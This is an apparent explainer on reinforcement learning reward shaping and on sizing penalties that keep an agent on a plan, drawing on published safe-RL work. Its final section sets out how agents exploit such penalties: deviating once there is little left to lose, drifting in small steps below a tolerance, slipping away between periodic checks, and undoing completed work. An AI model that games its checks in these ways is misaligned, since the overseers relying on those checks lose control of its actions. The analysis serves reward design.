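The first rule favours the plan but also rewards the loop. Rewarding each step only once removes the gain from looping and still favours the plan by 10 units. This requires a record of completed steps, which the agent must also observe to predict its own rewards. Rewarding the change in potential removes the gain from looping without such a record, as long as the potential depends only on the current state, but it also removes the plan's advantage.

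The zeros in the last row come from the end of the episode. An agent on the plan earns 1 unit for each of the first nine steps, then loses all 9 on the move to the goal, whose potential is zero. An agent that leaves after seven steps for a state with potential zero loses its 7 units immediately. Both end with a net progress reward of zero, so progress rewards of this kind give an agent no reason to prefer staying. A clawback penalty differs because it applies only to the agent that leaves. To make the plan the better choice, a designer needs such a penalty, or another reward that is not potential-based, and has to give up the theorem's guarantee.

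The designer can also put the plan into the task itself. Ng and his colleagues tested shaping on a grid where an agent had to pick up numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state included a record of the flags it had collected, and the potential estimated how much of the journey remained. The agent gained nothing by skipping a flag, because the task required all of them. The potential was needed only to help the agent learn, and the theorem guaranteed that a fully trained agent would still follow the order.

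### Why the potential must be zero at the end

The guarantee depends on how episodes end. If the final state keeps its potential, the total shaping reward becomes γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the agent gains by ending in a state with a high potential. Suppose that γ = 1 and the starting potential is 0. An episode can end at the goal, which gives a task reward of 5 and has a potential of 2, or in a dead end, which gives no task reward but has a potential of 8. Shaping raises the total reward for reaching the goal from 5 to 7 and for reaching the dead end from 0 to 8, so the agent does better by ending in the dead end.

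Setting the potential of both final states to zero solves the problem, because the agent then loses on its last move whatever progress reward it has gained. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) credits this requirement to a 2017 paper by Marek Grzes and adds that it also applies when a training program cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. Otherwise, an agent could keep its progress reward by being in a high-potential state when time runs out.

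The rule preserves the optimal policy but can still mislead an agent during training. Müller and Kudenko trained agents to cross a grid in which every step gave a reward of -1 and episodes stopped after 250 steps. To speed up learning, they lowered the potentials of all non-final states by a constant. Ending an episode then moved the agent from a large negative potential to zero, which produced a large positive reward even when the episode had run out of time. Some agents learned the task very quickly, but others got stuck returning to a place where an earlier episode had been cut off. In theory, those agents would eventually have found the goal, but they didn't find it within the training they received.

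### Turning a plan into a potential

*Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes and Kudenko, 2008) showed how a planner can supply the potential. The agent moved around a maze of 13 by 18 squares, divided into rooms and halls, and collected up to six flags before going to a goal square, where the episode ended with a reward proportional to the number of flags. The task is hard to learn because one flag lies close to the goal. An agent that finds the short route through that flag early may never discover that a longer route with more flags gives a larger reward.

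The planner represented the state by the room the agent was in and the flags it held, without tracking individual squares. It used two kinds of action, moving to an adjacent room and taking a flag, and produced a plan of 16 actions. The potential of any square was the number of the plan step that matched the agent's room and flags, so the agent gained about one unit whenever it completed a step.

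States outside the plan need a potential too. Grzes and Kudenko considered giving them all zero, but then an agent that left the plan would lose all the reward it had gained for following it. They rejected this because an agent could get stuck if the next planned step was impossible, since it would lose reward for any other move. Instead, they gave a state outside the plan the potential of the last planned state the agent had visited. If the agent could reach that outside state from several points in the plan, the program kept the highest value so far. Apart from a small effect of discounting, the agent neither gained nor lost reward by leaving the plan.

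Both choices use potentials, so neither would change the best policy if the potentials were fixed and zero at the end. Grzes and Kudenko wanted to avoid slow learning. An agent that loses 12 units whenever it steps off the plan may take a very long time to discover that a route through off-plan states is better, even though the theorem guarantees that it remains better.

The experiments tested the method with two learning algorithms, running each setting ten times. SARSA learns only from the moves the agent actually makes. Without shaping, it never learned to collect more than one flag. With the plan-based potential, it learned to collect all six, though not in every run. DynaQ also learns from moves it simulates in a model it builds of the maze. It averaged 5.4 flags without shaping and collected all six in all ten runs with the plan-based potential.

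Grzes and Kudenko also tried a potential based on the values of all 448 coarse states, which rose along a good path from anywhere in the maze and not only along one plan. With SARSA, it did worse than the plan-based potential. In the one run they examined in detail, the agent visited 202 coarse states, compared with 106 under the plan-based potential. They suggest that the agent spread its effort over many long paths and settled on the short route before it had learned any of the others well.

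These results come from one small maze. The definition of the potential makes no exception for the goal square, so if Grzes and Kudenko applied it as written, an agent that finished the whole plan kept a potential of 16 at the end. This would have favoured the plan, but probably only slightly, since the best returns were in the hundreds.

A potential of this kind can reward an agent for skipping steps. In one of their variations, they added a door that the planner did not know about between the rooms for steps 6 and 9 of the plan. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that went through the door received 0.99 × 9 − 6 = 2.91 units for advancing three steps at once. Agents learned to use the door. This was desirable in the maze, where the skipped steps only involved walking through a hall. If one of those steps had been a safety check, the agent would have received the same 2.91 units for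 skipping it.

Another drawback of counting steps is that it penalizes progress late in a long plan. Moving from step k to step k + 1 earns γ(k + 1) − k, which is positive only while k is less than γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 the limit is 9, so the tenth step earns nothing and every later step earns a negative reward. The optimal policy is unaffected, but an agent early in training may learn to avoid moves that it should repeat. With γ = 0.99, the problem starts only at the hundredth step.

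Müller and Kudenko recommend potentials that grow exponentially. If the potential doubles with each step, moving forward from a potential of Φ earns 2γΦ − Φ, which is positive for any γ above 0.5. With γ = 0.9, each step forward earns 0.8 times the current potential. The designer can then scale all the potentials down to suit the task's reward.

### A reward that preserves the destination

The cancellation that prevents loops also makes potential-based shaping a weak teacher. If an agent reaches a promising state by chance and then wanders off, its gain and its loss cancel, and the return from the start contains no sign that it was ever near the goal. Schubert and colleagues proposed a plan-based reward that avoids this by giving up part of the guarantee. The agent earns 1 for every step it spends in the goal region. Everywhere else, it earns

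(1 − Δ) × (k + 1)/L × g(d)

Here L is the number of states in the plan, and k is the position, counting from 0, of the planned state nearest to the agent, so (k + 1)/L rises as the agent gets further along the plan. The distance to that nearest state is d, and g is a function that equals 1 when d is zero and falls as d grows. Δ is a number between 0 and 1 that keeps the reward outside the goal region below the reward of 1 that the agent earns inside it.

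The robot experiments used Δ = 0.5 and a bell curve for g that falls to about 0.61 at a distance of 0.2. On a ten-state plan, an agent would earn 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 per step at the seventh state, and about 0.21 per step at a distance of 0.2 from it.

An agent can collect this reward repeatedly, since standing still at the seventh state earns 0.35 at every step. The designer is protected because the goal region always gives a higher reward. Schubert and colleagues prove that, with a high enough discount factor, an agent that acts optimally under the new reward ends up in the same region as one that acts optimally in the original task, though they do not prove that it takes the same route.

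How high γ must be depends on the distance to the goal. If an agent can earn at most 0.5 per step outside the goal region and needs ten steps to get there, the worst-case bound requires γ to be above 0.93. If it needs fifty steps, the bound is 0.99. The robots in the experiments used γ = 0.9, which meets the bound only for goals within seven steps. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes the agent could earn the maximum anywhere and would earn nothing on the way to the goal. When the agent can reach a noticeably higher reward every few steps, a much lower γ is enough.

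The proof also requires that the agent can stay in the goal region and keep earning 1 there. If the episode ended on arrival and γ were 0.9, an agent at the ninth of ten planned states could earn 4.5 by waiting there forever but only 1 by finishing. Using the formula in a task that ends at the goal would therefore recreate the problem of the agent on the ladder.

Unlike potential-based shaping, this reward can change which route is best. In the earlier example, with γ = 0.9, earning 1 per step forever is worth 10 on arrival, so the original returns are 3.9 for the ten-step plan and 5.9 for the six-step shortcut. Rewards for progress along the plan add about 1.3, raising its return to 5.2. The shortcut is still better, even if it runs too far from the plan to earn any of these rewards. But an eight-step shortcut that earned none of them would return only 4.8, so the agent would do better to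 follow the plan. The formula therefore creates a lasting preference for the plan, but that preference may be too weak to make the agent follow it.

Schubert and colleagues tested the new reward on a simulated robot that had to push a box across a table. They wrote the plan by hand using a model without noise, so the robot could not just carry it out. In the main experiment, they trained 40 agents with each type of reward. Some agents with the new reward succeeded consistently after about 300 training episodes, while none with a potential-based reward or no shaping did so within 1,500. The new reward also had an advantage in their other pushing and lifting tasks and with a second learning algorithm, although the advantage was small on the easiest task. They measured how close the box came to its goal, not how closely the robot followed the plan, so the results support the reward only as a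 learning aid.

### Potentials in current practice

Recent work has concentrated on making potentials easier to build and learn from. Müller and Kudenko's 2025 paper shows that even a perfect potential, the true value of each state, can fail if the agent's initial Q estimates are poorly chosen. On a 25-by-25 grid, agents whose estimates all started at −1, or all at 1, did not learn the task within 100,000 training steps. Agents that started at 0 learned quickly but took a long time to become reliable, and those that started at 0.01 did best. With this potential, an optimal move earns a shaped reward of exactly zero, so the agent can easily identify it only if its initial estimates suit that scale.

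*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) describes a way to learn the potential instead of writing it by hand. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, receives pairs of pictures from a robot's training and a short description of the goal, and indicates which picture is closer to success. A second, smaller model learns from these comparisons to score each picture, and the score serves as the potential.

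The method sets the potential to zero in final states and caps it at 0.9 elsewhere. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so if it also ends the episode, the last move earns at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the potential before that move were 5, the move would earn −4, and an agent that found the goal by chance could learn to avoid it. The scores change during training as the model learns, but the paper cites an earlier proof that the guarantee also holds for potentials that change over time.

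They tested their method against one that adds the learned score directly to the task's reward. Both improved on the unshaped reward in two of the five main tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave. In the other three, adding the score directly interfered with learning, while the potential-based version still helped. The comparisons came from small models and contained many errors. In the button-pressing task, only 59% of them were right, yet agents with the potential learned faster than agents with a detailed reward designed by people. Each result is an average of only five training runs.

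In another test, the researchers replaced the vision-language model with a program whose error rate they could set. When every comparison was wrong, agents did worse early in training than agents trained without shaping, but they still learned the task of opening the door. A misleading potential slows learning but does not change the behavior the agent eventually learns.

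## How large a deviation penalty should be

A deviation penalty has to be large enough that leaving the plan earns less than staying on it, but small enough that an agent that follows the plan still has a reason to continue if it is sometimes penalized by mistake. We can calculate both limits for the ten-step plan that gives a reward of one unit per step, though the numbers in that example are invented and the results are not from published work.

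As in the earlier example, past reward affects the agent's decision only if the penalty depends on it. A fixed penalty of 3 for leaving the plan is the same after two steps as after seven, while a full clawback takes back 2 units of reward after two steps and 7 after seven.

### Leaving and coming back

Suppose each step of the plan earns one unit of reward, and the agent can earn it more than once. If the agent leaves the plan and rejoins it m steps further back, it collects m units again. Without discounting, it gains from this loop whenever the penalty is below m. With m = 5 and a penalty of 3, each loop earns a net 2 units, and the agent can repeat it until the episode ends. If the designer's checks catch only half of the departures, the penalty has to exceed 10, because the agent is penalized in only half of the loops.

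An agent that has completed k steps can go back at most k steps. When detection is certain, a full clawback takes away the k units it has earned, and repeating the steps earns at most k, so the agent can at best break even. A fixed penalty has to be 9 units to prevent a profit for an agent that returns from the ninth step to the start, and an agent that slips after the first step then also loses 9 units.

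If each step is rewarded only once, the agent gains nothing by repeating steps, but it can still gain by deviating from the plan. If a deviation is worth 4 units and the agent can resume the plan afterwards whether or not it is caught, the penalty has to exceed 4 units when every deviation is detected and 8 when only half are.

### The stake at each step

In many systems, detection would end the episode. Suppose an agent leaves after k steps and takes the action worth 4 units. With probability p the checks catch it, and it then pays a penalty P and forfeits the 10 − k units it had yet to earn. Otherwise it resumes the plan and loses nothing. What it expects to lose by leaving is its stake:

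stake = p × (P + 10 − k)

Staying on the plan is the better choice when the stake exceeds 4. The table gives the stake for p = 0.5, without discounting.

| Steps completed (k) | No penalty | Half clawback (P = k/2) | Full clawback (P = k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 5 |

With no penalty, the threat of losing future reward deters the agent only when it has completed no steps or one. Half clawback deters it until it has completed four steps, when the stake equals the temptation. Full clawback keeps the stake at 10p throughout, because the designer can take back all the reward the agent has earned as well as withhold the rest.

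To be sufficient, the penalty must satisfy P > k − 2, so it has to grow by one unit for every unit of reward the agent has received. This is the argument for tying the penalty to past reward, which measures how much the agent's remaining reward has shrunk.

A fixed penalty of just over 7 would also deter the agent from deviating at every step, because the ninth step requires that much. It would be far larger than necessary at the start, where the future reward alone is enough.

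Full clawback can take away only what the agent earns from the plan, so it may not deter deviation when detection is unlikely. If the probability of detection, p, is 0.3, the agent expects to lose 3 units by deviating at any step, so it deviates whenever it can gain 4. The designer then has to improve detection, increase the reward for the plan, or set a penalty larger than what the agent has earned. With p = 0.1, clawback alone works only if the whole plan earns the agent more than 40 units.

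### False alarms and quitting

Checks also go off when the agent has done nothing wrong. Suppose each planned step triggers a false alarm with probability q, which ends the episode and takes back all k units. Suppose also that the agent may stop at any time and keep what it has. One more step then adds 1 unit with probability 1 − q and loses k units with probability q, so going on is worthwhile only while

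k < (1 − q)/q

At q = 0.15 the limit is 5.67. The agent takes the sixth step and then stops, because a seventh has an expected gain of 0.85 units and an expected loss of 0.90. Its expected total is 2.26 if it stops after six steps and 1.97 if it attempts all ten. It attempts all ten only if q is below 0.1. For a plan of n steps, q must be below 1/n, so a fifty-step plan needs a false-alarm rate below 2% per step.

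The fixed penalty of just over 7 does worse. At q = 0.15 it takes away an average of at least 1.05 units per step, more than the 0.85 the agent gains, so the agent never starts. Half clawback, whose limit is 11.3 steps, would let the agent finish, but after the fourth step it no longer deters the agent from giving in to the temptation.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an agent has little reason to protect reward that it will probably lose anyway. With q = 0.15 and p = 0.5, an agent can expect at most 2.26 units from the plan at the start, so its stake under full clawback is 1.13 rather than 5. The starting stake exceeds 4 only if q is below about 2.2%, whereas an agent with no temptation would still finish with q as high as 10%.

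A reward for completing the plan can keep an agent from quitting. At q = 0.15, an agent that has completed six steps has a 52% chance of completing the other four. An extra 1.5 units at the end raises the expected value of continuing to 0.522 × 11.5 ≈ 6.003 units, just over the 6 it would keep by stopping.

Deviations caused by the environment have the same effect as false alarms if the penalty ignores their cause. In Montesino Valle and Cashmore's grid world, one action in ten moved the agent at random. Some of those moves would have put the agent on planned squares, so q would have been somewhat below 0.1, which is close to the limit for a ten-step plan.

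### Discounting and late penalties

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, ten unit rewards given one step apart are worth 6.51 when the first arrives. A penalty given with the tenth reward is discounted to 0.387 of its face value, so a penalty of 10 units removes only 3.9 and leaves the agent 2.6 ahead. Cancelling all ten rewards takes a penalty of 6.51/0.387, or 16.8 units. The penalty has to be larger than the sum of the rewards because it comes after most of them, and potential-based shaping builds this correction into its rewards.

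A designer needs the 16.8 to make a run that ends in detection worth no more than one that never began. The 16.8 doesn't affect the agent's choice after the tenth payment.

Discounting has a different effect on the choice at the start of the plan. With p = 0.5, the stake there falls from 5 to 3.3, because most of the ten units are still some steps away. The agent loses another 0.3 on average by resuming the plan one step late, but the total is still below the temptation of 4. Full clawback does not help here, because the agent has not yet received any reward to take back. Adding a fixed charge of 1 unit to the clawback would be enough to deter the deviation in this example.

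Delay also weakens the penalty. If an audit finds a departure ten steps later, the agent discounts the penalty to 0.35 of its size when deciding whether to depart, so the penalty must be 2.9 times as large as an immediate one to have the same effect.

### Why the running total belongs in the state

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines a reward function as one that takes the current state, the action and the next state as inputs. A clawback doesn't fit this definition if the state records only the agent's position, because two agents in the same position can owe different amounts.

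Suppose two agents are each one step from the end of the plan. One has received 9 units of reward, and the other has received 5 because it skipped four steps. An action off the plan is worth 9, but it is always detected and triggers a full clawback of the reward received so far. The first agent should stay, since leaving nets 0 and finishing earns 1. The second should leave, since leaving nets 4. A policy whose only input is the position must treat both agents alike. If the two cases are equally common in training, it learns an average penalty of 7, so it estimates that leaving nets 2, more than the 1 from finishing, and leaves in both cases.

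Adding the running total to the state solves this. If every step gives one unit and the agent cannot skip any, the current step number is enough. Otherwise the agent needs a separate count, which increases the number of states in which it may have to learn what to do. For a ten-step plan, an eight-by-eight grid has 64 positions but 704 combinations of position and total.

### Published bounds on a sufficient penalty

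Theorems from safe reinforcement learning establish how large a penalty must be to keep an agent out of states that a designer has marked as unsafe. These theorems apply to plans if the designer treats every off-plan state as unsafe and the environment meets their assumptions.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, consider violations that an agent may be unable to avoid by the time they happen, such as a car that is going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. They assume that the environment involves no chance and that, once a violation has become inevitable, it follows within H steps. After a violation the agent receives −C at every step forever. Their bound is

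C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards the task can give in one step. The proof compares extremes. An agent heading for a violation can collect at most r_max for H steps before the charges begin, while a safe agent receives at least r_min forever. The bound makes the first total smaller than the second.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, C must exceed 0.11 if H is 1 and 1.87 if H is 10. These are equivalent to single penalties of 1.1 and 18.7 units at the time of the violation. Most of the increase comes from discounting, as with the late audit.

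Thomas and colleagues built the bound into an algorithm that learns a model of the environment, simulates ten steps ahead and updates C from the rewards so far. They tested it on four simulated robots, penalising three for falling over and one for touching the ground with its head. The algorithm's returns were similar to or better than those of the algorithms that didn't learn a model, and it committed a fraction of the violations. When they set C by hand, larger values reduced violations but slowed learning.

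Their appendix sketches an extension to environments with chance, but it does not give a usable penalty. It defines an action as safe if its chance of ever leading to a violation is below p, and assumes that any other action leads to one within H steps with probability at least q. (Here p and q are not the detection and false-alarm rates used earlier.) The derivation requires C × (qγ^H − p) to exceed a quantity that is positive when the task can give positive rewards. The appendix also notes that q cannot be greater than p, so the factor in brackets is negative and no positive C meets the condition. Raising the penalty also lowers the value of a safe action that sometimes leads to a violation, a problem that false alarms also create.

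Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, study a penalty charged once, on reaching a failure state. They also assume an environment without chance. They call the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever the viability kernel, and assume that an agent which leaves it fails within T steps. They prove that a finite threshold P* exists, and that above it every optimal policy avoids failure and is the best of the policies that do. In discrete time,

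P* = [R_out × (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min] / γ^T

Here R_out is the highest reward per step outside the kernel, R_leave is the highest reward for an action that does not lead into the kernel, R_stay is the lowest reward for an action that does, and V_min is the lowest value of any state inside the kernel for an agent that has to avoid failure. The threshold is the difference between the most an agent could gain by leaving and the least it could get by staying, scaled up for the delay before failure.

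The two bounds agree in a simple case. Suppose leaving the plan gives the agent 4 units of reward immediately, detection follows on the next step, every other reward is 0 and γ is 0.9. Both bounds then give a one-time penalty of 4.44, which is worth 4 when the agent chooses because it arrives one step later. If detection takes ten steps longer, P* rises to 12.7.

In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 point of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but a badly designed reward gives it 1 point per unit of time while it falls off the edge. With the discounting and dimensions used in their plots, the formula gives a threshold of 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and 39 if it lasts three. They conclude that when one unavoidable failure leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one. For a plan, this favours penalising the agent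 when it deviates rather than when the consequences appear.

In another example, a satellite has to hold its distance from a planet, with γ = 0.6. If the reward is 1 at the correct, stable position and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty is enough. If the reward is 1 anywhere near the correct distance, regardless of speed, the satellite can earn reward on its way to a crash, and the penalty has to reach 111. If the reward function instead penalises high speed and thruster use, the penalty has to reach 136, because safe states can then have negative value. The penalty needed therefore depends on the other rewards. For instance, rewarding closeness to a plan can raise it if an agent that has permanently left the plan still collects some of that reward.

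The theorem sets a minimum penalty but no maximum, because it assumes that the agent can always avoid failure, and the size of a penalty doesn't affect an agent that never incurs it. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to make the agent's behaviour worse where failure cannot be ruled out. They also warn that the analysis no longer holds when a neural network estimates the values, because a very low value outside the kernel can distort the estimates inside it.

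They also show that a penalty cannot reliably hold an agent to a chosen, non-zero rate of failure. In their example, the designer wants the agent to take a risky action 10% of the time. The best policy always takes the action if the penalty is below 10, and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, all rates are equally good, so the agent has no incentive to choose 10%. A designer who wants to permit occasional deviations needs a constraint on how often they occur.

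Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, do allow chance. They assume no discounting and that entering an unsafe state ends the episode. Their "Minmax penalty" is normally

(R_max − R_min) × D/C

where R_max and R_min are again the largest and smallest rewards, and D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, from any state and under any policy that eventually finishes. C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choice of policy affects its chance of ending safely. It is 1 when the agent has full control and approaches 0 when chance decides everything. For a ten-step task with rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty is 10 units with full control, equal to everything the plan can pay, and 20 units if C is 0.5.

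According to the theorem, a penalty above this size makes the optimal policy minimise the probability of reaching an unsafe state, whatever the task's rewards, and any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe. The second claim cannot be true for every task. Suppose one action reaches the goal for a reward of 1, another leads to an unsafe state, and all ordinary rewards are between 0 and 1. The formula gives a penalty of 1, but the agent would already choose the goal with a penalty of 0.5. The formula is therefore better understood as a cautious estimate of the penalty needed than as the minimum.

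Since D and C are hard to measure, Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate the penalty from the gap between the highest and lowest values it has seen or predicted. They first tested this in a grid world with lava, where random actions replaced a quarter of the agent's own. Small fixed penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. In a harder task with a simulated robot, any collision ended the episode. The estimated penalty led to far fewer collisions than three standard algorithms, two of them designed to respect constraints, but the robot also earned less reward. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) continues this approach, using the difference between the agent's highest and lowest estimated state values as the penalty.

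These experiments also show why designers don't just choose a very large penalty. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) describes the same trade-off for methods that turn a constraint into a penalty. The penalised and constrained problems are equivalent if the penalty factor exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier, the level at which breaking the constraint no longer improves the result. A factor far above that level can make the calculations unstable and reduce performance.

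### The crash rate that a driving reward tolerates

Researchers have often chosen penalties without such a calculation. In slides titled *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Brad Knox compares staying parked with driving halfway to a destination and crashing. If a car earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and −1 for the crash, the drive totals 3 and staying parked totals 0. The drive therefore earns more reward, although people would agree that staying parked is better.

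Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They could apply the analysis to nine of the reward functions, and Knox reports that seven of them ranked the crash higher. One reward function on the slides gives up to 1 unit per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed offset a collision. Another subtracts 50 for either a collision or running out of time, so before its smaller rewards are counted, a car that waits too long scores no better than one that crashes.

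A full clawback would correct the ranking in the four-stretch example. It would cancel the 4 units of progress, and the existing 1-unit crash penalty would leave the drive at −1. With a full clawback plus any crash penalty, a crashed drive would always score below a parked car, no matter how far it had gone.

Rewards need the right sizes as well as the right order, because a driver also has to weigh risks. Suppose a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. A 90% chance of success with a 10% chance of a crash then averages 4, so the agent would take a risk that most people would refuse. Knox finds the point at which the agent is indifferent between driving and staying parked, and converts it into kilometres per collision. The result can be compared with the records of human drivers, including drunk drivers and those aged 16 to 17.

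With these rewards, the agent is indifferent between driving and staying parked when one trip in six ends in a crash. If a trip is 10 kilometres long, that is one crash every 60 kilometres. The crash penalty would have to be nearly 100,000 for the agent to stay parked unless it crashes on fewer than one trip in 10,000. One of the two reward functions that ranked the parked car above the crash gives 1 for success and −10 for a collision. Ignoring a small time penalty, an agent maximizing that reward would accept a crash on up to one attempt in eleven.

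The same calculation works for a plan if the deviation penalty replaces the penalty for a crash. The designer can use it to find how often an agent must expect to be penalised before it would prefer not to start.

Knox also lists a practical problem with very large penalties. Some training programs clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. If the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision becomes a penalty of 1, the same size as a reward of 1 for arriving.

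Designers more often find the size of a penalty by training an agent, looking at what it does and adjusting the reward. Knox reports that 92% of 24 experienced practitioners had designed their latest reward function this way. A penalty tuned this way may suit only the training algorithm used to tune it. Knox found that a reward function that does best in one training set-up can do worse than other reward functions in a different set-up.

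### A penalty that depends on speed

*Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fuchs, Song et al., 2020) shows that the form of a penalty can matter as much as its size. Its agent drove in a realistic racing game and earned reward for progress along the centre line of the track. With no penalty for touching the walls, the agent ground along them instead of braking for sharp curves. With a fixed penalty, it either ignored the penalty or braked to a standstill to avoid any contact, depending on the penalty's size.

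Discounting contributed to the first problem. The agent chose ten actions per second in training, with γ at about 0.98, so a reward five seconds ahead counted for about 0.36 times as much as an immediate one. Braking reduces progress immediately, while much of its benefit comes after the curve.

Fuchs and colleagues solved both problems by making the penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed during contact. Doubling the speed doubles the progress per step but quadruples the penalty. A car that brakes before touching a wall receives a smaller penalty than one that hits it at full speed, so the agent can reduce the penalty gradually without standing still. On one track, the trained agent's lap took 75.913 seconds, while the fastest of more than 52,000 human players took 76.062. The agent also beat the best human times in the two other settings.

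Later agents kept the general design. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same reward, in which the wall term is meant to stop the car from saving time by hitting walls. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) adds a penalty for cutting corners, which is closer to a deviation penalty. Whenever at least three tyres are outside the track limits, the agent loses reward in proportion to its speed and the time it spends there.

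These penalties grow with the seriousness of the violation, not with the progress reward already received, so a car loses the same amount for hitting a wall at a given speed on the first curve as on the last. None of the racing, robot or grid-world agents described here was trained with a clawback penalty. The case for clawback in the ten-step example is therefore a calculation that these experiments don't test. A real agent might learn to quit, or fail to learn at all, at error rates other than those calculated.

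## How agents can exploit a deviation penalty

In the ten-step example, a large enough penalty makes a single detected departure from a fixed plan unprofitable. An agent may still gain by timing its deviation, keeping each departure too small to count, restoring the planned state before a check, or writing a plan that is hard to violate. A larger penalty often does little to stop this, because the agent either avoids the penalty or incurs it when it has little to lose. Yang and colleagues point out that each term a designer adds to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

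### Deviating when there is little to lose

In the earlier calculation for full clawback, detection ended the episode. Suppose instead that the episode continues, the agent can resume the plan where it left off, and each step earns its reward only once. Every deviation is worth 4 units, and the checks detect every one.

After seven steps, a first deviation gains 4 units and loses 7. The running total is then zero, so a second deviation gains 4 and loses nothing, which leaves the agent 1 unit ahead. The table shows the net gain from deviating several times in a row.

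| Steps completed | One deviation | Two deviations | Three deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | −3 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | −5 | −1 | 3 |

An agent gains by deviating whenever it expects the combined value of its opportunities to exceed its running total. Before the first step, a single opportunity is enough. After a false alarm takes away an obedient agent's 7 units, its next deviation carries no penalty. If the program lets the agent earn the cancelled steps again, even one deviation sets it back only by the time it takes to repeat them.

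Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, observed a similar effect with penalties for side effects, the unnecessary disruption an agent causes while pursuing its goal. One of their measures reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. In their test, a box blocked the way to a goal in a grid world. The agent could take the shortest path and push the box into a corner, where it would be permanently stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it aside. Both moves were irreversible and incurred the full penalty, so the agent took the shortest path. When the penalty instead grew with the number of states the agent had made unreachable, it took the longer path.

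A designer can repair the clawback by adding a fixed penalty of more than 4 units for every detected deviation. The penalty also applies to false alarms, so at a false-alarm rate of 15% per step, an agent that never deviates would lose at least 0.6 of the 1 unit it earns per step. Ending the episode at the first detection would also deter the agent at every point in the table, but the agent would then never practise returning to the plan.

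The agent may also be able to deviate without penalty after the last reward. If the program stops checking once it has rewarded the tenth step, the agent can deviate, gain 4 units and keep the 10 it already has. A delivery robot could follow its approved route to the ward and then return by an unapproved one. The designer can keep the checks running until the episode ends, so that all 10 units remain at risk, or hold back part of the reward until a final check. Longer monitoring costs money, and delayed rewards give a learning agent less guidance along the way.

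### Small departures that add up

Checks for deviation need some tolerance because robots slip and sensors are imprecise. Suppose a check compares each of a robot's moves with the planned move and allows a sideways error of up to 0.5 metres. A robot that drifts 0.4 metres to the same side on each of ten moves ends up 4 metres from its route without incurring a penalty. If the robot benefits from being there, raising the penalty from 10 units to 1,000 does nothing to deter it.

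The designer can instead measure the robot's total displacement from the route and set a limit of 2 metres, which the drifting robot would exceed on its sixth step. But a robot that is trying to follow the plan may exceed it too. If each move slips 0.3 metres to the left or right at random and the robot doesn't correct for it, about 4% of ten-step runs and most hundred-step runs would exceed the limit at some point.

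The limit therefore has to grow with the length of the plan, though not in proportion. After a hundred steps, random slips typically add up to about 3 metres, while deliberate drift adds up to 40. A limit of 10 metres would separate the two well, but an agent that gains by leaving the route could still go 9.9 metres from it.

Penalizing every departure in proportion to its size removes the penalty-free allowance, but it also penalizes ordinary slips. At 1 unit per metre, the slipping robot would lose 0.3 units per step. If the penalty instead grows with the square of the departure, as the wall penalty in Gran Turismo grows with the square of speed, the agent can reduce it by splitting a large departure into small ones. Ten departures of 0.1 metres would incur a tenth of the penalty for one departure of 1 metre.

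### Restoring the state before a check

Some checks read the state only at intervals, so an agent can deviate between readings without a penalty. Suppose a check reads a robot's position every five steps, and a reward of 4 units lies two steps off the route. The robot can leave just after one reading, collect the reward and return before the next. Without discounting, the delay doesn't reduce the return from the plan. With γ = 0.9 and five steps of the plan left, the delay reduces that return by about 1.4 units, but the detour adds 3.6. The size of the penalty makes no difference because the robot is on the route at every reading.

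In another of their grid worlds, Krakovna and colleagues showed that a penalty can give an agent a reason to undo its work. A vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. At every step, the agent loses reward in proportion to how much the current state differs from what it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start.

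The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so once the agent saves it, the intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent is penalized at every step it stays intact. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. Suppose the penalty is 1 unit per step and the agent removes the vase at step 5. If it keeps the vase off the belt, it loses 16 units and finishes with 34. If it puts the vase back and the vase is broken by step 9, it loses 4 units and finishes with 46.

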